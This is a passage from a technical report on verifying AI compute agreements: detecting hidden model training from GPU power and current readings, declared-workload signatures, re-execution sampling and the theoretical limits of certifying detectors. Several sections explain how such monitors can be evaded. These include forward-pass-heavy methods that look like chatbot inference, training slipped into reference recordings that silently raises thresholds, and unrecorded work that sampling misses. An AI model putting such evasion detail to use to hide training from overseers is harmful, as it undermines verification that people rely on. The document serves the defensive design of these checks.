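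The verifier could also split the algorithms by date. For example, the reference set might include methods up to the end of 2024, such as backpropagation, MeZO and LOZO, and the test might use methods from 2025 and 2026, such as evolution strategies for large language models, EGGROLL and SOLO. The verifier should date each method by when it first worked on a large model, because evolution strategies are decades older than their first use on large language models. The developers would have to fix the classifier's features and thresholds using only the older methods, which would be difficult if they already knew the newer ones. The split therefore works best when somebody freezes a classifier now and tests it on algorithms that appear in 2027.

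Pendlebury and colleagues summarise performance over time in one number, the area under time:

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_(N−1) + f_N)/2] / (N − 1)

where f₁ to f_N are the scores in successive periods. If a frozen classifier detects 95 per cent of the training methods from one half-year, 80 per cent from the next and 50 per cent from the third, its AUT is (0.875 + 0.65)/2, or about 0.76. The separate scores matter as well, because they show how soon the verifier needs to rebuild the classifier.

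Outside contributors can supply training jobs that the developers wouldn't think of. Lincoln Laboratory's blind tests suggest a way to do this. Contributors who haven't worked on the classifier would write training jobs and show that each one improves a model's performance on new questions. An organiser would record these jobs and a large set of permitted jobs on the same chips and software, remove the labels, and send the recordings to the developers, who would report which ones triggered an alarm.

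This would take a lot of work. In the 1998 test, each attack took between a week and a month to prepare. At that rate, one person would need between five months and nearly two years to prepare 20 contributed training jobs. The organiser would also need new contributions for every test, because developers learn from their mistakes on the sealed jobs and adjust the classifier.

The organiser must also decide what to publish. Rahman and Tajdari invited others to publish methods that defeat their classifier, so that they could improve it. This is a good way to find weaknesses during research, but once an agreement depends on a detector, a published method for defeating it would help an operator evade it, at least until the verifier fixed the problem. As a compromise, the organiser could publish detection rates for each class of algorithm and share the recordings only with developers.

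The published results should give the result for the worst class beside the average, along with the number of classes and the false-alarm rate on permitted work. For Rahman and Tajdari's test, that would mean reporting 42.6 per cent for the worst class next to the average of 92.2 per cent. The worst result can also mislead, since it may come from a few recordings or from a method that hardly trains the model, so the results should also show how much each method slows training. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models where they measured it. Failing to detect a method with a slowdown of that size is a serious weakness, but failing to detect one that makes training a thousand times slower matters much less, at least for large runs.

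The verifier also needs detection rates for whole runs, not just for thirty-second windows. An hour contains 120 such windows. If a classifier flags 43 per cent of the windows in every training run, it will flag about 52 in an hour, compared with about four for permitted work at a false-alarm rate of 3.1 per cent. The verifier could easily tell the two apart. But an average of 43 per cent could also mean that the classifier flags some runs almost continuously and others hardly ever, and watching for longer wouldn't help detect the runs it hardly ever flags.

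## Flagging whatever does not match a known or declared workload

Held-out tests can expose a weak classifier, but they can't give the verifier examples of a training algorithm that only the operator knows. The verifier can avoid needing such examples by investigating any job that doesn't resemble permitted work, instead of looking for jobs that resemble training. This requires recordings of permitted work only, which are easier to get. A secret training algorithm would then cause an alarm simply because it was unfamiliar.

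The verifier can collect its own examples of permitted work and flag whatever is unlike all of them. Alternatively, the agreement can require operators to declare their work, and the verifier can flag whatever does not match what they declared.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a job is

Novelty detection means learning from normal examples and flagging departures from them. The simplest version uses distance. Suppose each recording gives two numbers between 0 and 10: the strength of slow fluctuations in the current, and how often the chip goes quiet. Three recordings of a chatbot give (2, 8), (3, 8) and (2, 9), and three of an air-flow simulation give (8, 2), (9, 2) and (8, 3). The score of a new recording x is

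score(x) = distance from x to the nearest recording of permitted work

A new chatbot recording at (3, 9) scores 1, because it is one unit from (3, 8). Ordinary training at (8, 8) scores 5. With a threshold of 2, the verifier accepts the chatbot and flags the training, even though the verifier has never recorded any training.

Other programs estimate density, meaning how often permitted work produces readings close to the job's reading, x, and flag the job if the density is very low. This accounts for some jobs varying more than others. A reading two units from a chatbot's average may be routine if the number of users varies widely during the day, but unusual if that number hardly changes.

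Open-set recognition combines such a score with an ordinary classifier. The program keeps its labelled classes, which can include known kinds of training, but returns "unknown" when a job is too far from all of them. If the verifier added recordings of backpropagation near (8, 8), a job at (8, 7) would be labelled "training" and a job at (5, 5) would be labelled "unknown". The weather forecast that a closed-world classifier had to label as a chatbot, a simulation or training could now be labelled "unknown".

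In the same example, a training method made mostly of forward passes might land at (3, 7), only one unit from the chatbot, and the verifier would accept it. If a chatbot company installed a new model, its recordings might move to (6, 8), and the verifier would flag permitted work. No threshold corrects both errors, because one low enough to catch the training would also flag ordinary chatbot recordings, and one high enough to accept the new model would let through more unfamiliar training.

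Zeroth-order fine-tuning and evolution strategies are the methods most likely to resemble permitted work, because they spend most of their time on forward passes, as a chatbot does. If their power readings overlap with a chatbot's, the verifier has to measure something else that differs between them, such as network traffic or memory contents.

### Choosing the threshold

A distance of 3.6 means little by itself. A conformal p-value turns any score into a false-alarm rate. The verifier sets aside n recordings of permitted work that it didn't use as examples and scores them. For a new window with score s,

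p = (1 + number of set-aside scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues apply this formula to their data-centre power detector, using 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work. If 24 of those windows score at least as high as the window being tested, p is 25/5,001, or about 0.005.

The formula assumes that the new window, if it is permitted work, is exchangeable with the set-aside windows, meaning that they all come from the same source and their order of arrival carries no information. The new window's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1 per cent, however crude the score is. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a verifier who wants a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent needs at least 99 set-aside windows.

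The formula limits only false alarms. Training that resembles permitted work gets an unremarkable p-value, such as 0.4, so the verifier misses it. The limit also stops holding when permitted work changes, for instance after an operator installs new software, because the set-aside recordings no longer represent that work.

### Three false flags a day from one meter

Even when the assumption holds, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate creates a lot of work for inspectors. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so one meter monitoring only permitted workloads would flag about three of them a day. A thousand meters would flag 2,880. If an inspector needed an hour to resolve each one, the verifier would need 360 inspectors working eight hours a day.

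Kimpson and colleagues reduce the load by combining the windows. They convert each p-value into a factor

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the factors together as the windows arrive. The detector raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A p-value of 0.25 gives a factor of 1 and leaves the product unchanged, while the smallest p-value possible with 5,000 set-aside windows gives a factor of about 35. Two such windows in a row bring the product to about 1,250, so an obvious training run would cause an alarm within ten minutes.

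For permitted work, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 1/(2√p) over that range is 1. The product therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms. At that rate, a thousand meters would produce one or two a day. The test also flagged at least 87 per cent of simulated day-long runs under the strongest disguises that Kimpson and colleagues tried, although most five-minute windows of those runs looked like permitted work.

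The verifier would have to restart the test regularly, because the product typically shrinks by about 18 per cent per window on permitted work. After a month of only permitted work, it would be so small that even a run producing the strongest possible evidence in every window would take about 39 hours to cause an alarm. Restarting every day avoids this delay but adds a new 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm each day.

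The theorem also holds only if the p-values of different windows are independent. A harmless machine with a steady rhythm could produce low p-values for weeks, which would make a false alarm almost certain. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the verifier calibrate the detector on each site's power readings and list the equipment there that produces such rhythms, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments. Each exemption on the list would stop the detector from reporting training in some range of frequencies.

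### Approved signatures

Novelty detection is hard when permitted work is open-ended, as Sommer and Paxson argued about computer networks in 2010. An agreement can require operators to declare every workload, which limits what counts as permitted. Any undeclared workload then breaks the rules, whether or not it is training.

Scher and Thiergart proposed this for AI chips in 2024, under the name "signatures of high-level chip measures". The operator runs one of its usual jobs, such as answering questions with a particular model on 128 chips. An inspector reads the code to confirm what is running and records the chips' power draw and network traffic. These recordings become the job's approved signature. The inspector then gives up access to the code and checks from outside that the readings stay close to an approved signature. If they don't, the inspector asks to see the code again.

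An ordinary classifier has to work on chips, software and models that may differ from those in its reference set. A signature is recorded on the monitored chips, and the inspector has confirmed its label. Signatures also make it much harder for a dishonest operator to disguise hidden work, which must resemble one specific job and not just look unlike training. Baker and colleagues suggest recording signatures on the verifier's own hardware instead, which spares the operator an inspection but means that differences between chips are a problem again.

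Scher and Thiergart expect most chips to run a few popular inference jobs, so a short list of signatures could cover much of a data centre. They also expect a conversation's subject to hardly affect the readings. An inspector could therefore record the readings while a model answers questions about sport, and the operator could later use the same model for secret work without showing anyone the text. They thought the method could be ready in under two years, but they didn't know how stable signatures would be, how finely to define a workload, or whether each job's readings would be distinctive enough.

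### A signature check on one chip

In November 2026, Kimpson tried to answer these questions, having found no earlier test of a signature check that used measurements from outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was prefill, decoding and idling, while the undeclared work included ordinary training, non-AI jobs and training disguised in five ways.

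The check reduces each five-second window of current to 25 numbers, none of which depends on the signal's strength, and scores it with an isolation forest. This is a set of 500 random trees built only from windows of declared work. Each tree picks a feature at random, splits the windows into two groups at a random value, and keeps splitting. An unusual window soon ends up alone, while a typical one stays in a crowd for longer. The score is

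score = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits it takes to isolate the window, and c is the number expected for a random sample of the size each tree uses. With the software's usual sample of 256 windows, c is about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes five scores about 0.71.

Kimpson set the threshold at the score exceeded by 5 per cent of 340 other windows of declared work, recorded on a different day. That score was 0.629, which corresponds to about seven splits. The monitor scores a new window every second, each overlapping the one before, and raises an alarm only when three out of five in a row exceed the threshold.

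The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows for every kind of disguise, although its examples included no training at all. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a day of recordings with 188 stretches of training hidden among declared inference, the shortest about five seconds long. It detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. (An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, so those are weaker evidence.)

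The false-alarm results are less informative. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. It raised no alarms during those 29 minutes of decoding, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. The test day included no prefill.

The margin was also narrow. Windows of declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and windows of undeclared work between 0.66 and 0.71. The hidden run closest to declared work never scored below 0.658, but a different choice of threshold recordings could have raised the threshold to 0.641. An operator serving dozens of models would declare a much wider range of work, which would probably leave less room between declared and undeclared work.

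### When the recordings of declared work are wrong

The check depends on good recordings of declared work, some to train the forest and others to set the threshold. Kimpson repeated the test with some of these recordings missing.

| Examples | Recordings that set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, prefill, idling | Decoding, idling | All 188 stretches detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
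| Decoding | Decoding | An alarm was already on at the start of 164 of the 188 stretches | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decoding | Decoding, idling | All 188 stretches missed | No alarms |

When idling was missing from both sets, the monitor was useless, but the verifier could see that something was wrong. When idling was missing only from the examples, the verifier could not see the failure. Idle windows scored very high because the examples included none, and their scores raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. Almost no training scored that high, so the monitor raised no flags all day, just as a working monitor would with an honest operator.

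Training that gets into the recordings also causes silent failures. The threshold is the score that one declared window in twenty exceeds, so if one in twenty of the threshold recordings is really training, the threshold rises to the level of training scores. When this happened in Kimpson's test, detection of the hardest hidden run fell to zero. When training made up 7 per cent of the examples, the forest classified full fine-tuning as normal.

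Inspectors therefore have to witness the recordings and make sure that the operator can't train during them. They also have to test the finished monitor on known training, even though the check itself needs no examples of it. One such test would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 stretches, because it flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training windows. But the monitor with training among its threshold recordings would have passed, since it still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training. The test jobs need to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden work does, and nobody can be sure how closely an unknown algorithm resembles it.

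A reference needs recordings from more than one day. Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of decoding on a single day. On average, they flagged 29 per cent of decoding windows from other days, but 11 per cent from the rest of the same run. With recordings from several days, the full check flagged five of 850 decoding windows, each the first window of its run.

### Compared with classifiers

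Kimpson also scored the same recordings with several classifiers built from labelled examples of training. The hardest test was detecting training that shared the chip with declared inference, which happened in three runs. In two of them, one of the jobs paused regularly to keep to its share of the chip. In the third, the unthrottled run, neither job paused, and the readings were the closest to those of inference. The table gives the percentage of windows each detector flagged.

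| Detector | Unthrottled hidden training | Declared decoding | Declared prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classifier with examples of declared work, training and other disguises from the same chip | 100 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Classifier with new recordings made to Gargiulo and Kulp's design | 0.6 | 0 | 100 |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's forest without disguised examples | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
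| Gargiulo and Kulp's forest with disguised examples | 100 | 0 | 100 |

One of Gargiulo and Kulp's two forests flags all prefill, and it caught all three shared-chip runs. The other mostly accepts prefill, and it caught the two runs with pauses but missed the unthrottled run completely. Neither would be usable as it stands. A verifier would learn this only by testing the forests on the operator's own work, which requires much the same access as recording a signature.

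The comparison is limited because Kimpson rebuilt both forests from the published recordings and didn't quite match their published accuracy, with an F1 score of 0.89 instead of 0.955. The prefill figures in the table's first two rows are also probably too favourable, because they come from windows that were among the detectors' own examples.

A classifier with good examples from the monitored chip did almost as well as the signature check. Both detected all 188 hidden stretches, but the classifier raised three false alarms in the 29 minutes of decoding, while the signature check raised none. The classifier's threshold was fragile, because almost 99 per cent of the declared windows used to set it scored exactly zero, which made the threshold zero as well. Once the classifier had identified a window as AI work, a single vote for training from any of its 500 trees was enough to flag it.

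The signature check's main advantage is that it needs no examples of training, but its alarms are less informative. Ordinary training, disguised training and non-AI jobs all received similar scores, and the check was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared non-AI work, which the classifier correctly ignored. The check also flagged every window of a training run that discarded its updates. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads inspectors to ask questions but doesn't by itself show that anyone broke the rules.

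### Would it flag an unfamiliar algorithm?

All the training in this study used backpropagation, so the result for other methods is a prediction. The check would probably flag Forward-Forward, forward gradients and separate losses for each block, which all do extra arithmetic at every step. A new kind of job is enough to cause an alarm, as prefill did when Kimpson left it out of the examples.

Evolution strategies are harder to flag. A run that rebuilds 30 full-size perturbations of an 8-billion-weight model leaves a trace of about half a second at each update, perhaps once every 200 seconds. Four or five of the monitor's overlapping windows would contain the whole update, enough for an alarm if each scores above the threshold. But each window's 25 features summarise five seconds, so the update might not change them enough. Between updates the chip generates text, which with rank-one perturbations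 is almost the same work as declared decoding, so the check could well accept the run.

A declaration also lets the verifier test whether the answers come from the model the operator named. In an evolution strategy, they come from thousands of slightly different models.

### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Re-execution means repeating some of the declared work, with the declared inputs, on computers the verifier trusts and checking whether it gives the recorded output. The verifier can do this without recognising the kind of training involved. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that re-execution and code inspection would still work if people changed how they build AI. They thought that classifiers based on power or network traffic were tied to the methods of the time.

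Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how rival states might do this without revealing their data. Devices on the data centre's network cables compute a hash of everything that passes, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal its contents. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated room inside the data centre. There, each side's computers repeat the work separately and compare results. If everything matches, the verifier learns nothing else.

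The verifier needs surprisingly few samples. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding misreporting in 0.1 per cent of records, however many records there are. If every record covers the same amount of computation, 0.1 per cent of the records in a data centre with 10,000 chips is the work of about ten chips. Ten H100s would need about 11 days to reach 10²² FLOP, by the treaty draft's estimate. A verifier who checked 3,200 records a day would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of missing this misreporting for two days.

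Comparing the outputs is hard because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If the verifier has to accept small differences, a slightly altered model might pass. This matters for MeZO and evolution strategies, which change each weight only slightly.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs gave identical outputs down to the last bit when the chip model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between chips were the same. All of these are usually fixed except the batch size, which the operator can record as one whole number per forward pass. Some software for models with compressed integer weights can still give varying outputs, because it adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also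 wrote a program that reproduces the exact results of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. Such tools make comparing outputs a pass-or-fail test, which a slightly perturbed model should fail even if a person could not tell its answers from the original's.

Cankaya points out that a failed comparison could come from cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or checking software that misjudges an unusual case. False alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but the checks won't deter cheating if operators can blame every mismatch on a fault. Both sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches and how many faults are normal.

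### Work that leaves no record

Sampling can only find false records, so it misses training that the operator never records. Monitoring the cables helps, because a finished model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes and has to leave the data centre if anyone is to use it elsewhere. But the operator could keep the model inside, and the scores exchanged when training with an evolution strategy amount to very little data, so cable monitoring could miss the training too.

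The verifier would also like to show that the declared work left no room for anything else. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation a perfect power meter can't rule out on an A100, as a share of the chip's capacity. Ignoring the time available, the most it could be is

declared share × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) / (lowest energy per hidden operation) + allowance for idle power

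A declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, a difference of 1.09, and a hidden 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51. If the declared work fills 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, the hidden work could reach 0.42 × 1.09/0.51 + 0.26, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. This can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It is the worst case, because more declared work would leave less time for hidden work.

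The verifier can measure the declared work's real energy use by re-running it. Kimpson and colleagues assume that this reduces the uncertainty from 1.09 picojoules to about 0.05, which would lower the worst case to 0.34. The verifier would also need the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation, but no method of checking it from outside is ready for use. If the clock speed is unknown, the worst case stays near 1. Even 0.34 leaves room for a large hidden run, so the verifier would still need the signature check or inspections in addition to re-execution and a power meter.

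### The burden on operators who innovate

Declaring workloads is most burdensome for operators who change them. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors need access to the code again for every new type of workload with its own signature. Recording a workload is quick. Kimpson used about 14 minutes per run, so an operator with 20 models could record prefill and decoding for each of them, on three different days, in 28 hours of chip time. The delay and the exposure of secrets are bigger burdens. If an operator updated its serving software every month and waited two weeks for inspectors each time, its workloads would be flagged or shut down for about half the year.

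Some of this burden is avoidable. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site and have little contact with home, which would shorten the wait and reduce the risk of leaks. With re-execution, the operator's code could run in the isolated room without any inspector reading it, so a developer could declare a better training method and still keep it from a rival. But the operator would have to store all the inputs and outputs and replace any software whose results vary from run to run.

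A research group may run hundreds of new programs in a week, too many to approve a signature for each. Signatures therefore suit chips that provide a steady service. An operator could keep research on separate chips, where inspectors would rely on re-execution, code review or strict limits on the amount of computing.

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could hinder innovation, expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They propose monitoring only large-scale computing, such as thousands of chips used for months. This would spare universities and small companies, but it would also miss evolution strategy runs like the one that fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 128 GPUs. Scher and Thiergart think it may be necessary to monitor fairly small data centres too, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Evolution strategies would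 make that easier still. A lower threshold would catch more of this work, but it would also require a larger number of honest researchers to declare what they run.

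## Whether robustness to unseen workloads can be certified

A certificate is a proved bound on a detector's errors that holds for every case in a stated set, whereas a held-out test measures errors only on the jobs it includes. With a certificate, a verifier could promise, for example, to catch at least 97 per cent of training in the stated set, including training that nobody has recorded.

The set of cases a certificate covers matters as much as its percentage. The binomial interval for weak disguise families covers only families from the same source as the first 20, and the sampling formula for re-executed work covers only work that the operator recorded. Ideally, an agreement would have a certificate covering every method of improving a model's weights. For a detector that uses power readings, this would require proof that every such method produces readings that differ from those of permitted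 work, which nobody has shown.

### Small changes to a reading

Image recognition has some of the best-developed certificates, because tiny changes to a picture's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any classifier into one whose answer provably stays the same near each input. The new classifier adds different random bell-curve noise to each of many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common label. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

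The label can't change if the input moves by less than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the size of the noise, p_A is the share of copies that get the winning label, and p_B is the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.977 becomes about 2. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared parts.

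Suppose a workload classifier reduces each recording to 25 numbers, rescaled so that each normally varies by about 1, and with σ = 0.5 it labels 97.7 per cent of the noisy copies of one recording as training and the rest as inference. R is then 0.25 × (2 + 2) = 1. If all 25 numbers shifted by 0.19, the total change would be √25 × 0.19 = 0.95, which is less than R, so the label would still be training.

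The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it applies to a random forest as well as to a neural network. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius. A verifier has to estimate the shares by sampling. If the classifier labelled all of 1,000 noisy copies as training, the verifier could be 99.9 per cent confident only that the true share was at least 99.3 per cent, which gives a radius of about 1.23.

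The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a classifier that labelled about 67 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, and could guarantee correct labels for 49 per cent of photographs against changes of size 0.5. For changes of size 3, the guarantee covered 12 per cent of photographs, and the classifier was right about 44 per cent of unaltered ones. A change of size 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white.

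A verifier could use this certificate to show that sensor noise or a slight drift in calibration won't change a label. The certificate doesn't extend to a new training algorithm, because each guarantee covers only recordings close to a particular one, and recordings of the new algorithm may be far from any recording of known training. The guarantee also applies equally to wrong labels. If a classifier mistakes an evolution strategy for a chatbot, and 97.7 per cent of the noisy copies agree, every recording within a distance of 1 is guaranteed to get the same wrong label.

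### The limit set by overlapping readings

Suppose the verifier knows exactly how often each possible reading occurs in permitted work and in the training it wants to catch. Let p(x) be the share of permitted windows that give the reading x, and q(x) the share of training windows that do. The total variation distance between the two workloads is

TV = ½ × sum over all readings of |q(x) − p(x)|

It is 0 if the two workloads produce every reading equally often, and 1 if they have no readings in common. For any detector,

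detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV

A detector can be described as a list of readings that trigger an alarm. Its detection rate is the sum of q(x) over the list, and its false-alarm rate is the sum of p(x). The difference is the sum of q(x) − p(x), which is largest when the list contains exactly the readings that are more common in training. Since p and q each sum to 1, the amount by which q exceeds p on those readings equals the amount by which it falls short on the others. Each amount is therefore half the sum of |q(x) − p(x)|, which is TV. A detector that decides some cases at random averages over several lists, so it can't do better.

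Suppose a meter gives four possible readings:

| Reading | Permitted windows (%) | Training windows (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 40 |
| Medium | 30 | 30 |
| High | 15 | 20 |
| Very high | 5 | 10 |

The distance is half of 10 + 0 + 5 + 5, or 10 per cent. A detector that flags "high" and "very high" catches 30 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the permitted ones. No classifier using this meter can achieve a gap of more than 10 percentage points between those two rates.

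At low false-alarm rates, detection is worse than the bound suggests. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the bound allows up to 11 per cent detection, but the best possible detector achieves only 2 per cent, by flagging one in five of the "very high" readings, which are twice as common in training. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that, for a given false-alarm rate, the best detector flags the readings with the highest ratio of q(x) to p(x). Kimpson and colleagues computed a ceiling of this kind for their simulated data-centre power. On undisguised training, their tracker's detection rate was within 0.04 of the ceiling, so a better program could hardly improve on it without a better meter.

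Processing the readings can't increase the distance either. A frequency spectrum or a neural network's output is calculated from the readings, so any alarm rule based on it is still a list of readings. An additional kind of sensor can increase the distance, and so can more time. If the windows in the example were independent, the distance over n windows would be at least

1 − Bⁿ, where B = sum over all readings of √(p(x) × q(x))

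B is about 0.991 here, so the distance over the 288 five-minute windows in a day would be at least 0.92. A small difference in each window becomes obvious over a day, but longer monitoring doesn't help if the readings are identical throughout.

Evolution strategies may fall between these cases. If only one five-second window in 40 contained an update and the other 39 looked exactly like a chatbot's, the distance for a single window would be at most 0.025, and a detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate could flag at most 3.5 per cent of the windows. But a day would contain 432 updates, so a verifier who combined the windows might still detect the training.

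A test that tells training from other workloads sets a minimum for the distance between the two groups. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 98.9 per cent of training windows and 3.1 per cent of the others, so the distance must be about 0.96 or more. A failed test does not set a maximum, because a better test may still separate the groups. Gargiulo and Kulp's forests missed part of the training under one disguise, and a rule based on the optimizer update later caught nearly all of it from the same readings of electrical current.

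Nobody knows the distribution of readings that an unseen algorithm would produce, so a certificate for a whole set of algorithms has to hold for the one whose readings are closest to those of permitted work. If the set includes an algorithm whose readings have the same distribution as those of permitted work, the highest detection rate that anyone can guarantee is the false-alarm rate, perhaps 1 per cent. Improving the classifier can't change this. To guarantee more, a verifier would have to prove that every algorithm in the set leaves some minimum trace in the readings, which is a question about computation and physics.

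### Learning from permitted work alone

In practice, a verifier knows less than this, because it can record permitted work but not the unfamiliar training. Machine-learning researchers use the term out-of-distribution detection for the general problem of deciding whether an input comes from the same source as the examples. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a program trained only on familiar examples can solve this problem.

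They consider a set of possible situations, each with its own familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and proportion of the two. Detection is learnable for the set if some program's error approaches the lowest achievable error as it gets more examples, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set. They prove that detection is not learnable for the set of all possible situations, except in trivial cases.

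The difficulty arises because the two kinds of input overlap. Suppose permitted jobs give readings from 1 to 6 and unfamiliar jobs give readings from 5 to 10, with each reading in a range equally likely. The best response to a reading of 5 is to accept the job if nine in ten jobs are permitted, and to flag it if nine in ten are unfamiliar. The examples contain no unfamiliar jobs, so they give no information about the proportion, and any fixed rule will be wrong in one of the two cases.

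A verifier can partly avoid this problem by fixing a false-alarm rate instead of minimising total error, but the limit from the total variation distance still applies. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar impossibility results for another measure of success that needs no threshold, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

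Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, detection with standard neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital readings meet this condition, but 25 numbers of 16 bits each can take more than 10¹²⁰ combinations of values, so meeting it gives a verifier little practical help.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the restriction on the type of classifier and the limit on the number of examples. Detection was still impossible in general when the familiar and unfamiliar data did not overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite set of examples fits many different situations. If permitted jobs have given readings of 3.1 and 3.2, the values in between might all belong to permitted work, or some might belong to an unseen training method.

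Detection becomes possible under stronger assumptions, most of which Garov and Chaudhuri worked out:

| What the verifier can assume about the readings | Can a detector learn from permitted work alone? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| Permitted and unfamiliar work never give the same reading | Not in general |
| At least a known distance separates permitted readings from unfamiliar ones | Yes, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it needs |
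| At least a known distance separates them, and permitted readings stay within a region of known size | Yes, with a number of examples known in advance |
| They never coincide, and common readings shade gradually into rare ones at a known rate | Yes, and the number is known in advance if the region's size is |

If an unfamiliar job is assumed to be more than a known distance from anything permitted work can produce, that distance can serve as the threshold for the last section's nearest-recording detector. The detector then always flags the job, because every recording is of permitted work. Recording more permitted work reduces false alarms but doesn't affect this guarantee.

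A distance threshold can certify detection of unseen algorithms, but only those in a stated set. In one example, a threshold of 2 would catch every training method whose readings always lay more than 2 units from anything permitted work could produce. But a training method made mostly of forward passes gave a reading only one unit from a chatbot recording. That method is outside the set, so the certificate, though correct, doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch it.

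Fang and colleagues also found a condition for cases where the familiar inputs can have only a finite number of possible distributions. For each distribution, a single classifier must come close to the lowest achievable error both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. One detector would then have to work for backpropagation, evolution strategies and any later training algorithm. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every scenario. Garov and Chaudhuri are more hopeful, suggesting that practical detectors succeed because real data has helpful properties such as a clear separation. That is less reassuring for a verifier, because the operator could choose a training algorithm without the separation.

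### A guarantee against false alarms

A verifier can record permitted work, so it can bound the chance of a false alarm without knowing anything about training. Kimpson and colleagues' test, which multiplies one factor per window, has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm. The proof doesn't involve training, so a new training algorithm can't invalidate it.

The guarantee can fail badly if the windows are not independent. Suppose that a harmless machine at each site fixed the site's p-value for the whole day. Any site with a p-value below about 0.24 would raise an alarm within the day, because a factor slightly above 1 passes 1,000 after 288 multiplications. About 24 per cent of innocent sites would therefore raise an alarm, instead of 0.1 per cent. The dependence at real sites would be less extreme.

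Averaging the factors would avoid the need for independence. Each factor averages at most 1 for permitted work, so the mean of a day's factors does too, even if the windows are closely related. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 20 at most one time in 20, so an alarm at 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent per day. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would mean setting the alarm at 1,000, which would take far more data. With 5,000 recordings of permitted work, no factor can exceed about 35, so the mean can't either. Raising that maximum to 1,000 would take 4 million five-minute recordings, or 38 years of data from one meter.

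The multiplying test also has a limited detection guarantee. If the windows are independent, it will eventually flag any job whose p-values have a geometric mean below 0.25. The geometric mean, the average suited to numbers that are multiplied together, is about 0.37 for permitted work. With a geometric mean of 0.1, the product grows by a factor of 1.58 per window and passes 1,000 in about an hour and a quarter. A job with a geometric mean of 0.3 also differs from permitted work, but its product shrinks, so the alarm will probably never go off.

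This happened in the simulations, where the test flagged 44 per cent of 200 runs under the most effective disguise within an hour and 75 per cent within six hours. For 25 of the runs, the factors didn't grow on average, so watching for longer would not have helped. A test designed for smaller differences might catch some of them. To apply the guarantee to an unfamiliar algorithm, the verifier would have to know what p-values the algorithm would produce, which it doesn't.

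### A limit on hidden computation

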